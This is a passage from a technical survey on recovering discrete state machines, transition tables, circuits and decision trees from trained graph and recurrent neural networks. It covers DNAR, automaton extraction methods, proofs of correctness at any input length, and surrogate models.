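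After every step, the network also maps each node and each edge to one of a few states. In the first version, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova needed at most five node states and four edge states for any task. Breadth-first search needs two of each. A node is either discovered or not, and an edge either is or isn't a pointer to a node's parent. Training relaxes both kinds of choice using a softmax with Gumbel noise and a falling temperature. After training, argmax replaces the softmax.

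Edge weights, node numbers and other unbounded inputs, which Rodionov and Prokhorenkova call scalars, stay in a separate channel. They never enter a state or a message, and they affect only which neighbour a node attends to. The edge with the smallest (or largest) scalar gets a mark, which is supposed to matter only in choosing between neighbours that are otherwise equal. For example, an undiscovered node with discovered neighbours 3 and 8 takes the message from 3.

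Some algorithms also compute new numbers. DNAR does this with three operations, each switched on or off (1 or 0) by the state of a node or edge:

new s(v) = inc(v) + keep(v) · s(v) + sum over neighbours u of push(u→v) · s(u→v)

new s(v→u) = inc(v→u) + keep(v→u) · s(v→u) + push(v) · s(v)

Here s(v) is the number stored at node v and s(v→u) is the number stored on the edge from v to u. The network can add 1 to a number, keep it, or push it from an edge to a node or from a node to an edge. It can't multiply a number by a factor such as 0.98, so small errors in the weights can't affect the arithmetic.

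### One step of Dijkstra's algorithm

Dijkstra's algorithm settles nodes in order of their distance from a source. At each step it compares the edges that lead from a settled node to an unsettled one and picks the edge that gives the smallest total distance.

Take four nodes with edges A–B of weight 4, A–C of weight 1, B–C of weight 2, B–D of weight 3 and C–D of weight 7. A is the source. Suppose that A and C are settled, at distances 0 and 1, and that each has already pushed its distance onto its outgoing edges. (The node states in this example are illustrative.)

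| Edge | Number on the edge | Leads from settled to unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0 + 4 = 4 | yes |
| A→C | 0 + 1 = 1 | no |
| C→A | 1 + 1 = 2 | no |
| C→B | 1 + 2 = 3 | yes |
| C→D | 1 + 7 = 8 | yes |

The two smallest numbers are on edges between settled nodes. Attention has to rank these edges lower because of their states, whatever their numbers. Of the three remaining edges, C→B has the smallest number, so attention selects it. B receives C's message and becomes newly settled, and C→B becomes the pointer to B's parent. The edge then pushes its number, 3, to B as B's distance.

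In a further update, with no new node selected, B pushes its distance of 3 onto its outgoing edges and changes from newly settled to settled, so that it pushes only once. B→D now holds 3 + 3 = 6. At the next selection, this is less than the 8 on C→D, so D gets the distance 6. The network only had to determine which edge weights to add, here 1, 2 and 3, and never had to estimate the distance itself.

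Selecting a single edge requires a comparison across the whole graph. In the first version, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova handled this with a form of attention in which only one node per step receives a real message and all others receive an empty one. The final version uses one architecture for all tasks and adds a virtual node connected to every other node.

### Test scores

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained DNAR with hints, using random graphs of at most 16 nodes, and tested it on graphs of up to 1,600. The tasks come from SALSA-CLRS, a benchmark for graph algorithms. The two baselines, GIN and PGN, are message-passing networks with continuous states. Each cell gives the percentage of graphs with a completely correct output, first at 16 nodes and then at 1,600, averaged over five training runs.

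| Task | GIN | PGN | DNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 92.5, 0.0 | 100, 0.0 | 100, 100 |
| Depth-first search | 0.0, 0.0 | 19.9, 0.0 | 100, 100 |
| Shortest paths (Dijkstra) | 49.8, 0.0 | 89.5, 0.0 | 100, 100 |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 29.7, 0.0 | 69.9, 0.0 | 100, 100 |
| Maximal independent set | 3.3, 0.0 | 98.6, 5.2 | 100, 100 |
| Eccentricity | 25.3, 16.0 | 100, 83.0 | 100, 100 |

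Eccentricity, the largest distance from a given node to any other, is the only task on which a baseline still does well at 1,600 nodes.

A whole-graph score counts a graph as correct only if every node is correct, so even a small error rate per node makes failure almost certain on a large graph. On breadth-first search with 1,600 nodes, PGN found the right parent for 98.5% of nodes but got no graph completely right. If its errors were independent, the chance of getting all 1,600 nodes right would be 0.985¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100 billion.

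The same network without discrete states did no better than the baselines. A single network trained on all six tasks together, with a separate input and output layer for each, also performed perfectly. Training on one task took less than an hour on one GPU.

### Checking every transition

DNAR's design allows the same kind of exhaustive check as a finite transition table. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the one message it receives, and the message depends only on the sender's state. With m node states there are therefore only m² cases to run. For breadth-first search the correct table has four entries:

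| Current state | Sender's state | Next state | Entries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| discovered | either | discovered | 2 |
| not discovered | discovered | discovered | 1 |
| not discovered | not discovered | not discovered | 1 |

An edge's next state depends on its own state and on what passed along it in each direction, which is either nothing or one of m messages. With n edge states this gives n(m + 1)² cases, or 18 for breadth-first search. Five node states and four edge states would need 25 and 144 cases. By comparison, a table with five states that records only which states are present among the neighbours has 160 entries, and one that counts up to 3 has 5,120. (The DNAR figures leave aside the virtual node and assume one type of scalar. Each further type has its own attention head, which delivers a message of its own and multiplies the cases.)

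The table stays small because hard attention ignores how many neighbours are in a state, but this also means a node can't check in one step whether exactly three of them are alive, as the Game of Life requires. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova give the example of averaging over all neighbours, which takes their model several steps and an ordinary attention network only one.

The transition table also omits which message a node receives. If an undiscovered node has one discovered and one undiscovered neighbour, and its attention selects the undiscovered one, the node stays undiscovered even though all four entries of the table are correct. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova therefore also check that the attention scores of an undiscovered node always rank discovered neighbours above undiscovered ones. This check is also finite, because the scores depend only on the states and the mark.

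The mark needs its own test because it depends on the scalars, which have infinitely many possible values. Training could have produced a network in which the mark lowers the score for some combination of states, so that a node does not select the neighbour with the smallest number. The node would then report the wrong parent in breadth-first search and could settle at the wrong distance in Dijkstra's algorithm, even though every state transition passed its test. Because the mark is either present or absent, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could check its effect for every pair of states, and they found that it always raised the score in their trained models.

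Raising the score is enough only if edges in different states don't compete for the same mark. In the paper's description, the mark goes to the edge with the best scalar among all edges to a node. If that is literally true, an undiscovered neighbour with number 1 would get the mark, and nothing would separate the discovered neighbours 3 and 8. If instead the best edge in each group of edges with the same states gets its own mark, the test is sufficient.

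In the first version, the network included the scalar itself in the score instead of a mark. Suppose qualifying edges start with 10 points and others with 0, and each edge's scalar is subtracted. A qualifying edge with scalar 3 scores 7 and wins. On a larger graph, a qualifying edge with scalar 12 scores −2 and loses to a non-qualifying edge with scalar 1, which scores −1. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova pointed out that training can make the gap between starting scores large enough if the scalars are bounded. But path lengths can grow with the graph, so a gap that was sufficient in training may be too small on larger graphs, while a mark has the same effect at any path length.

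### What the check proves

If the network passes all these tests and starts in the right states, it agrees with the algorithm at every step on every graph, by the same induction as for the distance automaton. The extracted rule, the trained network and the target algorithm then have the same transitions. This is the stepwise match described earlier, and it requires no search for a map from vectors to states because the network's states are already named.

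The proof applies to one set of trained weights, so each new training run needs its own check. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found training robust in practice but can't guarantee that it will always find the right transitions. The conclusion that the outputs are correct also relies on the textbook proof that the algorithm is correct.

The experiments also assume that the number of steps is known, and finding it required running the original algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova consider it trivial to add final states that signal the end, but they did not add them. The argument also assumes that arithmetic on scalars is exact. Computers round sums of decimal numbers, so two paths of equal length can get slightly different totals, and the network may then choose a different parent than it would with exact arithmetic.

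### Who supplied the rule?

DNAR's states are the hints. During training, the network receives the correct states before each step and learns to predict the correct states after it. The trainer therefore chose the states and labelled the transitions, and could have written down the table without training a network. On this view, enumerating the transitions confirms that training succeeded but reveals no rule that the trainer didn't know.

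The objection is mostly right, because choosing the states is a large part of designing an algorithm. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) calls finding the right hints "important and non-trivial". But Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's hints did not label which neighbour a node should attend to or which operations it should apply to the scalars, so the network had to work these out from their effects.

A sorting experiment shows how much a trainer may have to supply. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) adapted DNAR to insertion sort, which moves each new value left past all larger ones. After training on sequences of length 16, their network sorted every test sequence of length 64 and 128. They had supplied the graph (a chain of nodes), the result of every comparison between neighbouring values, six node states, and labels for all state changes.

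The node whose turn comes next still has to detect when the current value has reached its place, which may happen far away in the chain. A virtual node had all the information needed to determine this, but it learned to do so only after Mylonas and Spyropoulos added a separate label for whether the current round of swaps was over. Without that label, the network sorted 0% of sequences correctly, even at length 16.

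Hints alone don't make an ordinary network follow an algorithm either. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also trained a standard continuous network on insertion sort with hints, and applied its output layer to the hidden vectors after each step. At step 4, this already gave the sorted sequence for 32 of 64 inputs, although insertion sort needed at least 14 steps for each of them. The network had learned to sort by some other method, largely without using the hints.

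A continuous network can reproduce every training hint and still learn the wrong rule. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, trained 23 networks to run breadth-first search on graphs of at most 16 nodes. Six matched every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on long chains of densely connected groups. One of these was exact until step 16, when it began marking nodes as reached too early. By step 17 it had marked all 1,024 nodes as reached.

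These networks carried both a discrete record of the reached nodes and a continuous hidden vector from step to step. They also received each node's number of neighbours as an input, and neighbour counts that were rare in training gradually pushed the hidden vector towards "reached". Resetting the vector every four steps repaired five of the six networks. Networks that never carried a vector between steps made no errors on the chains, but they found the right parent for only 69% of nodes in random graphs with 800 nodes, where many nodes have more neighbours than almost any in training. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi removed the neighbour count from the original networks, the networks were right for every node.

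They did not test DNAR, but both problems involve things its design excludes. DNAR carries no continuous vector between steps, and a real number can affect an update only through the mark. Using discrete states without a separate channel for numbers would remove only one of the two problems.

### Learning from single instructions

In January 2026, Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues supplied the rule even more directly, by training a network on an algorithm's local instructions. In return, their method gives a guarantee before training instead of a check afterwards.

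Each node has a memory of bits, divided into blocks. An instruction has the form "if this block contains this pattern, set these bits to 1". In each step, a node carries out every instruction whose pattern matches. Part of the memory is reserved for messages, with a separate slot for each possible sender, so that messages from different neighbours don't mix. If no node has more than D neighbours, D² + 1 slots are enough for any two nodes within two edges of each other to have different ones.

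For example, two connected nodes can compute whether both hold a 1. Each copies its bit into its own message slot and sends it to the other. Each node then has both bits in its slots, and an instruction for the pattern 11 sets the result to 1.

The training set contains one example per instruction. A memory of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible contents, about 10³⁰, too many to enumerate as Rodionov and Prokhorenkova enumerate their transitions. The proof therefore has to show that a network trained on single instructions also handles every combination of them. It uses a formula for the average prediction of infinitely wide networks after training. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues show that this average is on the correct side of zero for every bit, so a threshold at zero gives the right bit. A single trained network's prediction varies around the average and may fall on the wrong side of zero, but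 averaging the predictions of many independently trained networks reduces this variation.

The main theorem covers every algorithm in the LOCAL model of distributed computing whose node memory, message size and number of neighbours per node are bounded. In this model, nodes exchange messages with their neighbours in rounds and may compute anything between rounds. The training set grows linearly with the size of states and messages and quadratically with D. The number of networks to average grows polynomially with D, but only logarithmically with the number of nodes and rounds.

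Some algorithms also need a different number for every node. With l bits per number, the results for breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford hold for at most 2ˡ − 1 nodes (1,023 for ten bits), while message flooding has no such limit.

The experiments cover much less than the theorem. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues calculate that even message flooding can require thousands of networks when l or D is below 10, though fewer were enough in their tests. They tested the other three algorithms only with the formula for infinitely wide networks, on 100 random graphs each, with two to seven nodes, and all outputs were exactly right. This is evidence that the instructions are correct, but not evidence about networks that someone could train.

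Correct instructions can also fail if too many of them write to the same bit. In a star-shaped graph, the centre had one instruction per message slot, and each could set the same bit to 1. The predicted value for that bit fell as the number of these instructions grew, and from nine nodes on it was no longer positive, so the message was lost. Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues solved this by passing the signal along a chain of helper bits, which takes more steps. Whoever writes the instructions must therefore also express the algorithm in a form the network can learn.

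### Training without hints

Without hints, the network has to find its own states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tried this only for breadth-first search, because its runs are short and two node states are enough. They trained on final outputs alone and searched over graph sizes, numbers of states, temperature schedules and training lengths, but no model reached a perfect validation score.

The best models with k states tended to use them as distance labels, one for each of the first k layers around the starting node. Beyond those layers, no labels were left, and the models' updates no longer resembled breadth-first search. Most of the correctly predicted parents were in the first k layers.

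This is a sensible solution for small graphs. A node's parent is always in the previous layer, so a model that labels nodes by layer can find it. With enough states, the model could probably have reached a perfect validation score, but it would still have failed on any graph deeper than those it was trained on. In Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's sample from the SALSA-CLRS training distribution, 99% of graphs were at most five edges deep, so six labels would cover nearly all of them.

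Rodionov and Prokhorenkova conclude that one should look for perfect validation scores with as few states as possible. They argue that with two node states and two edge states, a perfect score on sufficiently varied data implies that the rule is right on graphs of any size. Two states leave no room for labelling layers and allow few possible rules. A table for two node states and two messages has four entries with two options each, so there are only 16 such tables. For each wrong rule, one can add a graph on which it fails to the validation data, and then only correct rules can score 100%. With five states there are 5²⁵ node tables, about 3 × 10¹⁷, which is too many to rule out this way.

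The argument depends on the variety of the data as much as on the number of states, since Mordvintsev's seven different four-state automata all fitted the same training string. It also requires knowing the minimum number of states needed to express the correct rule. It provides only a criterion for recognising a good rule, and none of the hint-free models met it, so they remain difficult to train.

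Diff-FSA also had no hints, but it learned to label even and odd distances, which amounts to a breadth-first search. That task is easier, though, because a node only has to output one of two labels, not choose a parent by number.

There has been little progress since on finding the states themselves. In September 2026, Mylonas and Spyropoulos still listed the automatic discovery of discrete states as future work. Continuous networks are easier to train without hints, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova cite studies in which training without hints had advantages over training with them. But a continuous network has no list of states, so anyone who wants its transition table first has to find states in its hidden vectors.

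## Recovering states from continuous hidden vectors

An ordinary recurrent graph network gives each node a vector of real numbers at every step. Writing the network as an automaton requires sorting these hidden vectors into finitely many groups and treating each group as a state. Any clustering program can produce groups, but most groupings don't give an automaton that behaves like the network.

### The grouping condition

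All vectors in one group must move to the same group under every possible input, and they must all give the same output. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* states this formally for recurrent networks that read a string symbol by symbol. Let f(h, x) be the hidden vector that follows h on input x. For every group X and every input x, there has to be a single group Y with

f(h, x) ∈ Y for every h in X

If this holds and the starting vector is in the right group, a table over the groups gives the network's output at every step on every string. The proof is the same induction as for the distance automaton.

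Grouping vectors by their current output isn't enough. Suppose a node stores one number h, receives a message m of 0 or 1 in each step, and outputs 1 when h exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Its update is

h′ = 0.6h + 0.4m

Nodes at h = 0 and h = 0.45 both output 0, but they can't share a state because the message m = 1 moves them to 0.40 and 0.67, where the first still outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. If we grouped them anyway and took the group's transitions from h = 0, both messages would lead back to the same group and the automaton would never output 1. Starting from h = 0, the network outputs 1 after two messages of 1 in a row, which move h to 0.40 and then to 0.64.

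Splitting the group repairs this error but exposes others. The message 1 takes h above 0.5 exactly if h was above 1/6, so the group with output 0 needs a cut at 1/6. The message 0 leaves h above 0.5 only if h was above 5/6, so the other group needs a cut there. Looking further ahead adds more cuts:

| Steps ahead | New cuts | Groups so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/6, 5/6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5/18, 13/18 | 6 |
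| 3 | 25/54, 29/54 | 8 |
| 4 | 17/162, 37/162, 125/162, 145/162 | 12 |

This process never ends, because each step back produces a new cut. A cut at t becomes one at 5t/3 for the message 0 or (5t − 2)/3 for the message 1. At least one of these lies between 0 and 1, and the denominator triples each time, so no cut repeats. The values a node can reach from h = 0 come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, so every cut separates some of them. In exact arithmetic, therefore, no finite automaton matches this update on runs of every length, although 12 groups are enough for runs of four steps.

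### When a recurrent network contains an automaton

Researchers first extracted automata from recurrent networks that read strings. Omlin and Giles (1996) divided the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, treated each cell as a state, and used one vector per cell to determine the transitions. Other researchers clustered recorded vectors with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres. Researchers using either approach fix the groups before looking at the transitions, so the grouping condition may not hold. Omlin and Giles could extract different automata from the same network.

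Kolen had already objected to this practice in *Fool's Gold* in 1993. In one example, a network with three hidden units outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. From every point, the network output A at the start, B after one step and A after ten, but after 17 steps it output A for some points and B for others. Nearby vectors in a chaotic network like this one eventually separate, however small the groups are. A table built from these groups then has several next states for the same entry, even though the network is deterministic.

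Kolen also argued that the machine we find depends on how we divide the space. Suppose we record at regular intervals whether a rotating dot is in the left or right half of a circle, writing "l" or "r". We get runs of r's followed by runs of l's of almost the same length. Across dots with different speeds, these sequences form a language that no finite automaton recognises, because it would have to store the number of r's it has read. If we divide the circle into three regions instead, the language belongs to an even more complex class, although the dots move as before.

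This objection is weaker for a network that has its own outputs. The dot has none, so the observer has to invent the symbols. Once the outputs are fixed, the coarsest grouping that satisfies the condition is unique. It groups two vectors together exactly when they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs, which is also Kolen's definition of a state. Two people may still extract different tables, but if both tables satisfy the condition, removing redundant states makes them identical.

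Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden vectors to mimic the minimal automaton, the one with the fewest states. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains that if the computation is also robust, the states correspond to separate regions that each have some width. Small errors then leave a vector in the right region. A related result is that networks with noise in their hidden units can perform only finite-state computations. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof*, repaired an error in the original proof of this related result.

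The update with 0.6 and 0.4 doesn't contradict this. Its cuts come arbitrarily close together, and noise of any size would push some values across a cut, so its exact behaviour on long runs isn't robust. But Casey's 1996 theorem assumes that the network performs a finite-state computation, which a trained network may not do. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learned to predict languages no finite automaton can process.

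### Queries, counterexamples and merging

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, changed the groups of hidden vectors during extraction whenever they found evidence against them. They used Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, which learns an automaton by asking whether given strings belong to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. They answered the first question with the network's classification of each string. Answering the second exactly is probably intractable, so they approximated the answer by comparing the proposed automaton with a second one, defined by a rough grouping of the hidden vectors.

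Suppose two strings lead to hidden vectors in the same group but to different states of the proposed automaton. L* proposes only minimal automata, so there is a continuation after which the automaton accepts one string and rejects the other. The method runs both extended strings through the network. If the network classifies either string differently from the automaton, L* receives that string as a counterexample. If both classifications match, the same continuation leads to different results from two vectors in one group, so the method splits the group. In the earlier example, the vectors 0 and 0.45 and the continuation "1" would cause such a split.

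Each split and each counterexample is therefore based on a specific string. Weiss and colleagues point out that even when the two automata agree, both could still differ from the network.

They tested the method on gated recurrent networks, which were in common use at the time. It found the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over two symbols, in under two seconds. In 54 further experiments with random languages, it recovered the exact target language 36 times. By comparison, dividing each hidden unit's range into two intervals produced no complete automaton within 1,000 seconds for any of the networks trained on random languages, and often generated more than 60,000 states.

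The method also exposed networks that had learned the wrong rule. One network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses, but extraction showed that it accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign. The search ran for 400 seconds without producing a useful automaton. The last complete one had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Another network was trained to recognise balanced brackets, which a finite automaton cannot do for arbitrarily deep nesting. Almost every counterexample let the extracted automaton handle one more level of nesting, until the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

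Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, needed only a fixed sample of strings. They built a tree with one state for every prefix of these strings and recorded the network's hidden vector and classification for each. They merged two states if their classifications were the same and the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, exceeded 0.99. Merging creates loops, so the automaton can also classify strings outside the sample. With 300 strings, the automaton matched the network on the first six Tomita grammars. On the seventh, the method averaged 99.6% accuracy and found the exact automaton in three of five attempts, while the accuracy of k-means was close to chance.

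The extracted automaton depends on the similarity threshold for merging. At 0.5, excessive merging on one grammar produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string. At 0.99, the automaton had many redundant states, which a standard minimisation removed. A threshold of 0.99 works because the hidden units have values between −1 and 1, and in many trained networks most are close to one of these limits. If all 100 units were exactly at a limit, two vectors that differed in a single unit would have a similarity of 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 would merge only identical vectors.

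Merrill and Tsilivis found that longer training made extraction easier, even after the network had reached 100% accuracy. They needed far fewer strings to recover the correct automaton after 20 passes through the training data than after 2, though accuracy was 100% both times. They speculate that further training pushes the units' values towards their limits, which brings vectors for the same state closer together.

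### Differentiable Exact Learning

In November 2026, Papazov and colleagues went further and proved extracted automata correct for inputs of every length. Their controllers read a grid cell by cell, so they process a sequence and are not graph networks. Besides the softmax version, there is one with a real-valued hidden vector and one learned matrix A for each symbol x:

h(t) = A[x(t)] h(t − 1)

Further matrices turn the hidden vector h into scores for what to write and where to move. The individual numbers in h have no fixed meaning, because multiplying all hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusting the other matrices to compensate gives a controller with exactly the same actions. This can change the distances between vectors, so no single distance can separate the states in every controller.

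The extraction procedure for these controllers, metric extraction, therefore searches for a suitable distance:

1. Run the trained controller on random inputs and record its hidden vectors.
2. Link all vectors that are within a distance ε of each other. Vectors connected by a chain of links form one state.
3. Give each state the transitions of its vectors, and merge states until each has only one next state per symbol.
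4. If this leads to an inconsistency, halve ε and start again.

The result satisfies the grouping condition for the recorded vectors and leaves all other transitions undefined. In one experiment, the extracted graph stopped changing after 23 recorded runs. But the update with 0.6 and 0.4 would need more and more states as the runs became longer and more varied.

For the softmax controllers, Papazov and colleagues continued training with a penalty for spreading probability across options, equal to 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The penalty is 0.5 for two options at 0.5 each, 0.18 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 only when one option has probability 1. They gradually increased its weight, which reduced the second-largest probabilities to about 10⁻⁷, and then kept the most probable option in each entry. Diff-FSA is rounded the same way, but here training had first pushed the probabilities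 much closer to 0 or 1.

Neither procedure usually returns the automaton that generated the training data:

| Task | States in the original | Metric extraction | Softmax and rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 11 | 22 | 17 |
| Binary multiplication | 32 | 61 | 52 |
| Simulating any Turing machine | 15 | 44 | 28 |

The extracted automata nevertheless take the same actions as the original at every step. The proofs divide each algorithm into phases, such as "propagate a carry" or "return to the marker", and list which states of each automaton belong to which phase. The proof for binary addition with the 22-state automaton has 27 phases and 50 transitions to check. In each case, both automata must write the same symbol, move the same way and enter the same next phase. A separate argument shows that valid inputs never lead outside these cases, and induction then covers runs of any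 length. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, Papazov and colleagues verified them, and a program checks the individual transitions. Five of the eight proofs cover metric extraction, and three cover the softmax controllers.

These proofs are about the extracted automata. To conclude that the neural controllers are also correct, one needs a further assumption for each procedure.

Metric extraction assumes graph stability, meaning that the procedure returns the same graph, apart from the names of the states, however many more runs one records. If this assumption holds, any run of the controller follows the graph, because adding that run to the recordings would not change the graph. The 23 runs are evidence for stability, but no finite number of runs can establish it.

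For the softmax controllers, the assumption is that leakage is bounded. The hidden vector is a probability distribution over states, and its total difference from the intended state must stay below some ε at every step on all valid inputs. If the score of each correct action exceeds those of its competitors by more than ε plus twice the rounding error in the scores, the controller always takes the correct action. Leakage can accumulate, so a tiny amount at each step doesn't guarantee the bound. The longest addition tests took about 50 million steps. If 10⁻⁷ of the intended state's weight leaked at each step and none returned, less than 1% would remain at the end. The controllers' success on these tests suggests that leaked weight returns or does little harm, but the assumption must hold for runs of every length.

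Longer tests can't remove the need for such assumptions in general. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of such controllers, a test length that would settle whether the two always agree. They also construct a 14-state controller that performs every step correctly on binary additions with up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Someone who only needs a correct adder can avoid the problem by running the extracted automaton. Kolen made the same point earlier about networks discarded after extraction.

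### What changes on graphs

A network that reads strings receives one symbol at a time from a fixed alphabet, but a node in a graph network receives its neighbours' hidden vectors, which also need grouping. Therefore, if two nodes are in the same group and their neighbours match one to one by group, the two nodes must also share a group after the update.

Suppose the message in the earlier update is the largest h among the neighbours instead of a 0 or 1. A node at 0.45 with one neighbour at 0.55 moves to 0.49 and outputs 0. If the neighbour is at 0.95, the node moves to 0.65 and outputs 1. Both neighbours output 1, so grouping by output puts them in the same state. The grouping fails here because the two neighbours lead to different outputs even for nodes that start with exactly the same hidden value.

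Splitting a group also has wider consequences on graphs than on strings, because it changes the possible inputs to every other group. If the aggregation records only which groups are present among a node's neighbours, four groups give a table of 64 entries, and splitting one group in two raises this to 160. If the network sums the neighbours' vectors instead, there may be no finite table, and small differences within a group can add up across many neighbours.

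Sampling is also harder on graphs. There are only eight strings of three binary symbols, but if nodes have one of two labels and at most three neighbours, a node can have about two million different surroundings within three steps. One also cannot simply feed a chosen hidden vector to a node as its next input, because that vector has to arise at a neighbour in an actual graph. The method of Weiss and colleagues faces another obstacle because it repeatedly compares the outputs of two automata. This is routine on strings, but by Principato and colleagues' theorem, no algorithm can do it for all bounded-counting automata on graphs.

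### Graph neural cellular automata

Grattarola, Livi and Alippi (2021), in *Learning Graph Cellular Automata*, trained graph networks to act as the transition rule of a cellular automaton. A small network processes each node's state, the model sums transformed versions of the neighbours' states, and another small network computes the node's next state from this sum and the node's own state. Grattarola et al. show that a large enough model can represent any rule with finitely many states, but training may not find it. Diff-FSA later outperformed this kind of model on most tasks.

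In the first task, 1,000 random points divided a square into cells, and each cell was either 0 or 1. A cell switched if more than 42% of its neighbours were 1. The model predicted single steps with 100% validation accuracy. It also stayed on the correct trajectory for 1,000 steps when it ran on its own predictions, each rounded to 0 or 1.

This rounding ensures that the grouping condition holds, because each step starts from only two possible states. One could therefore check such a model case by case. A cell with k neighbours has 2(k + 1) possible situations, so 180 cases cover all cells with one to 12 neighbours. The network still computes with real numbers within each step, but it has no continuous memory from one step to the next.

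Grattarola and colleagues also trained a much smaller network for the same rule, with only two hidden neurons. Its inputs are the cell's state and the share of neighbours that are 1. One can calculate a readable rule from the published weights. A cell at 0 switches when this share exceeds about 0.417, and a cell at 1 switches when it exceeds about 0.419. Both thresholds are slightly below the target of 0.42. The difference can only affect cells with at least 31 neighbours, for example when 13 of 31 are 1, so a test on ordinary cells would probably miss it.

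The other two tasks had no finite set of states to recover. One was to imitate 100 simulated birds that adjust their positions and velocities to those nearby. The model's error per step was about 10⁻⁷, but these errors accumulated, so it produced similar flocks but could not follow the true flight paths. The other task was to move nodes to given positions, such as the points of a three-dimensional rabbit. Models trained to arrive after exactly ten steps oscillated around the target on four of five shapes. When the number of training steps varied between 10 and 20, the models settled at the target on all five. Grattarola and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design these models to be interpretable.

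### Circuits instead of states

*MINAR* (February 2026) describes a method that instead looks for a circuit in a continuous graph network, meaning the set of connections between neurons that a task depends on. For each test graph, the method creates a corrupted copy with the same edges but different input values, such as zero for every edge weight. To estimate how much each connection contributes to the change in output, it multiplies the change in the sending neuron's activity by the gradient of the loss at the receiving neuron, then averages the result over all nodes and graphs. Starting with the highest-scoring connections, it adds complete paths from input to output, so that the circuit can run as a network of its own.

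In the network trained on two steps of Bellman-Ford, this reduced 18,240 connections to a circuit of ten. The circuit alone had a test error of 0.055, compared with 0.058 for the full network, and removing it raised the error to about 21,900. The circuit had shrunk during training, from 73 connections after 1,000 passes through the data to 31 after 2,000. Networks trained from other starting weights had circuits that worked the same way but used different neurons.

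A second network learned shortest distances and also whether a node is reachable from the source at all. It had 100% test accuracy on reachability, but its circuit was almost identical to the one for distances. The weights show how it decides:

reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × internal distance value

The score is positive, meaning "reachable", when the internal value is below about 9. This shortcut works because unreachable nodes keep a very large starting value. But the formula also implies an error that the test graphs did not reveal. If edges were heavy enough, the network would call a reachable node unreachable. Breadth-first search, the target algorithm, would not make this error because it ignores edge weights.

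The formula is a rule in the sense of this subject, even though it has no finite table. A person can predict from it what the network will do on a new graph and where it will fail. However, the method itself found only the connections, and people had to work out from the weights what they compute. In another version of the Bellman-Ford network, they found that several neurons together compute the smaller of two numbers a and b as

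min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

The learned weights only approximate this. The correction begins when a is about 3% larger than b, rather than as soon as a exceeds b. Replacing the circuit with the exact formula would therefore give a cleaner rule than the one the network follows.

Larger circuits are much harder to translate. *MINAR* also covers a network trained on seven tasks at once, including depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm and finding edges whose removal disconnects a graph. The shared part of the network has 99,712 connections. Circuits built from the 500 highest-scoring connections overlapped strongly for the three algorithms that use edge weights, and also for the three tasks related to depth-first search. This overlap indicates which tasks use the same connections, but not what those connections compute. The network's accuracy on depth-first search was only 36% on graphs of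 80 nodes, so even a correct translation of that circuit would give a procedure that is usually wrong at that size.

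## Decision trees and logical formulas fitted to a network's behaviour

It is impractical to work out by hand what a circuit with hundreds of connections computes. One can instead fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's recorded inputs and outputs. A surrogate can replace the update function at every step, which keeps the message passing visible, or it can map the input graph directly to the final prediction.

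### A tree for every update

*DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) replaces every update function with a decision tree. To allow this, the network is trained with a small set of states from the start. After each step, a softmax with Gumbel noise puts every node in one state, and the aggregation counts a node's neighbours in each state. The design follows the stone age model, except that the counts have no upper limit, which gave better results. A small neural network computes the next state from the node's own state and the counts. Another turns the input features into the first states, and a third turns the recorded states into a prediction.

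After training, Müller and colleagues run all training graphs through the network and record what goes into and comes out of each of these small networks. They then fit one decision tree to each set of recordings. Because the states are categories, this is an ordinary classification problem. Each question in an update tree has one of three forms:

- Is the node in state s?
- Does it have more than y neighbours in state s? (The fitting procedure chooses y.)
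- Does it have more neighbours in state s than in state t?

Without comparisons between two counts, a tree would need a long series of questions about single counts to find out which is larger.

The table gives test accuracy, averaged over ten splits of the data, and the total number of decision nodes in all trees. Infection, BA-Shapes and BA-2Motifs are synthetic datasets. The molecules in Mutagenicity are labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, and those in BBBP by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier.

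| Dataset | Network | Trees | Pruned trees | Decision nodes | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 205 | 26 |
| BA-Shapes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 30 | 21 |
| BA-2Motifs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 141 | 13 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 375 | 91 |
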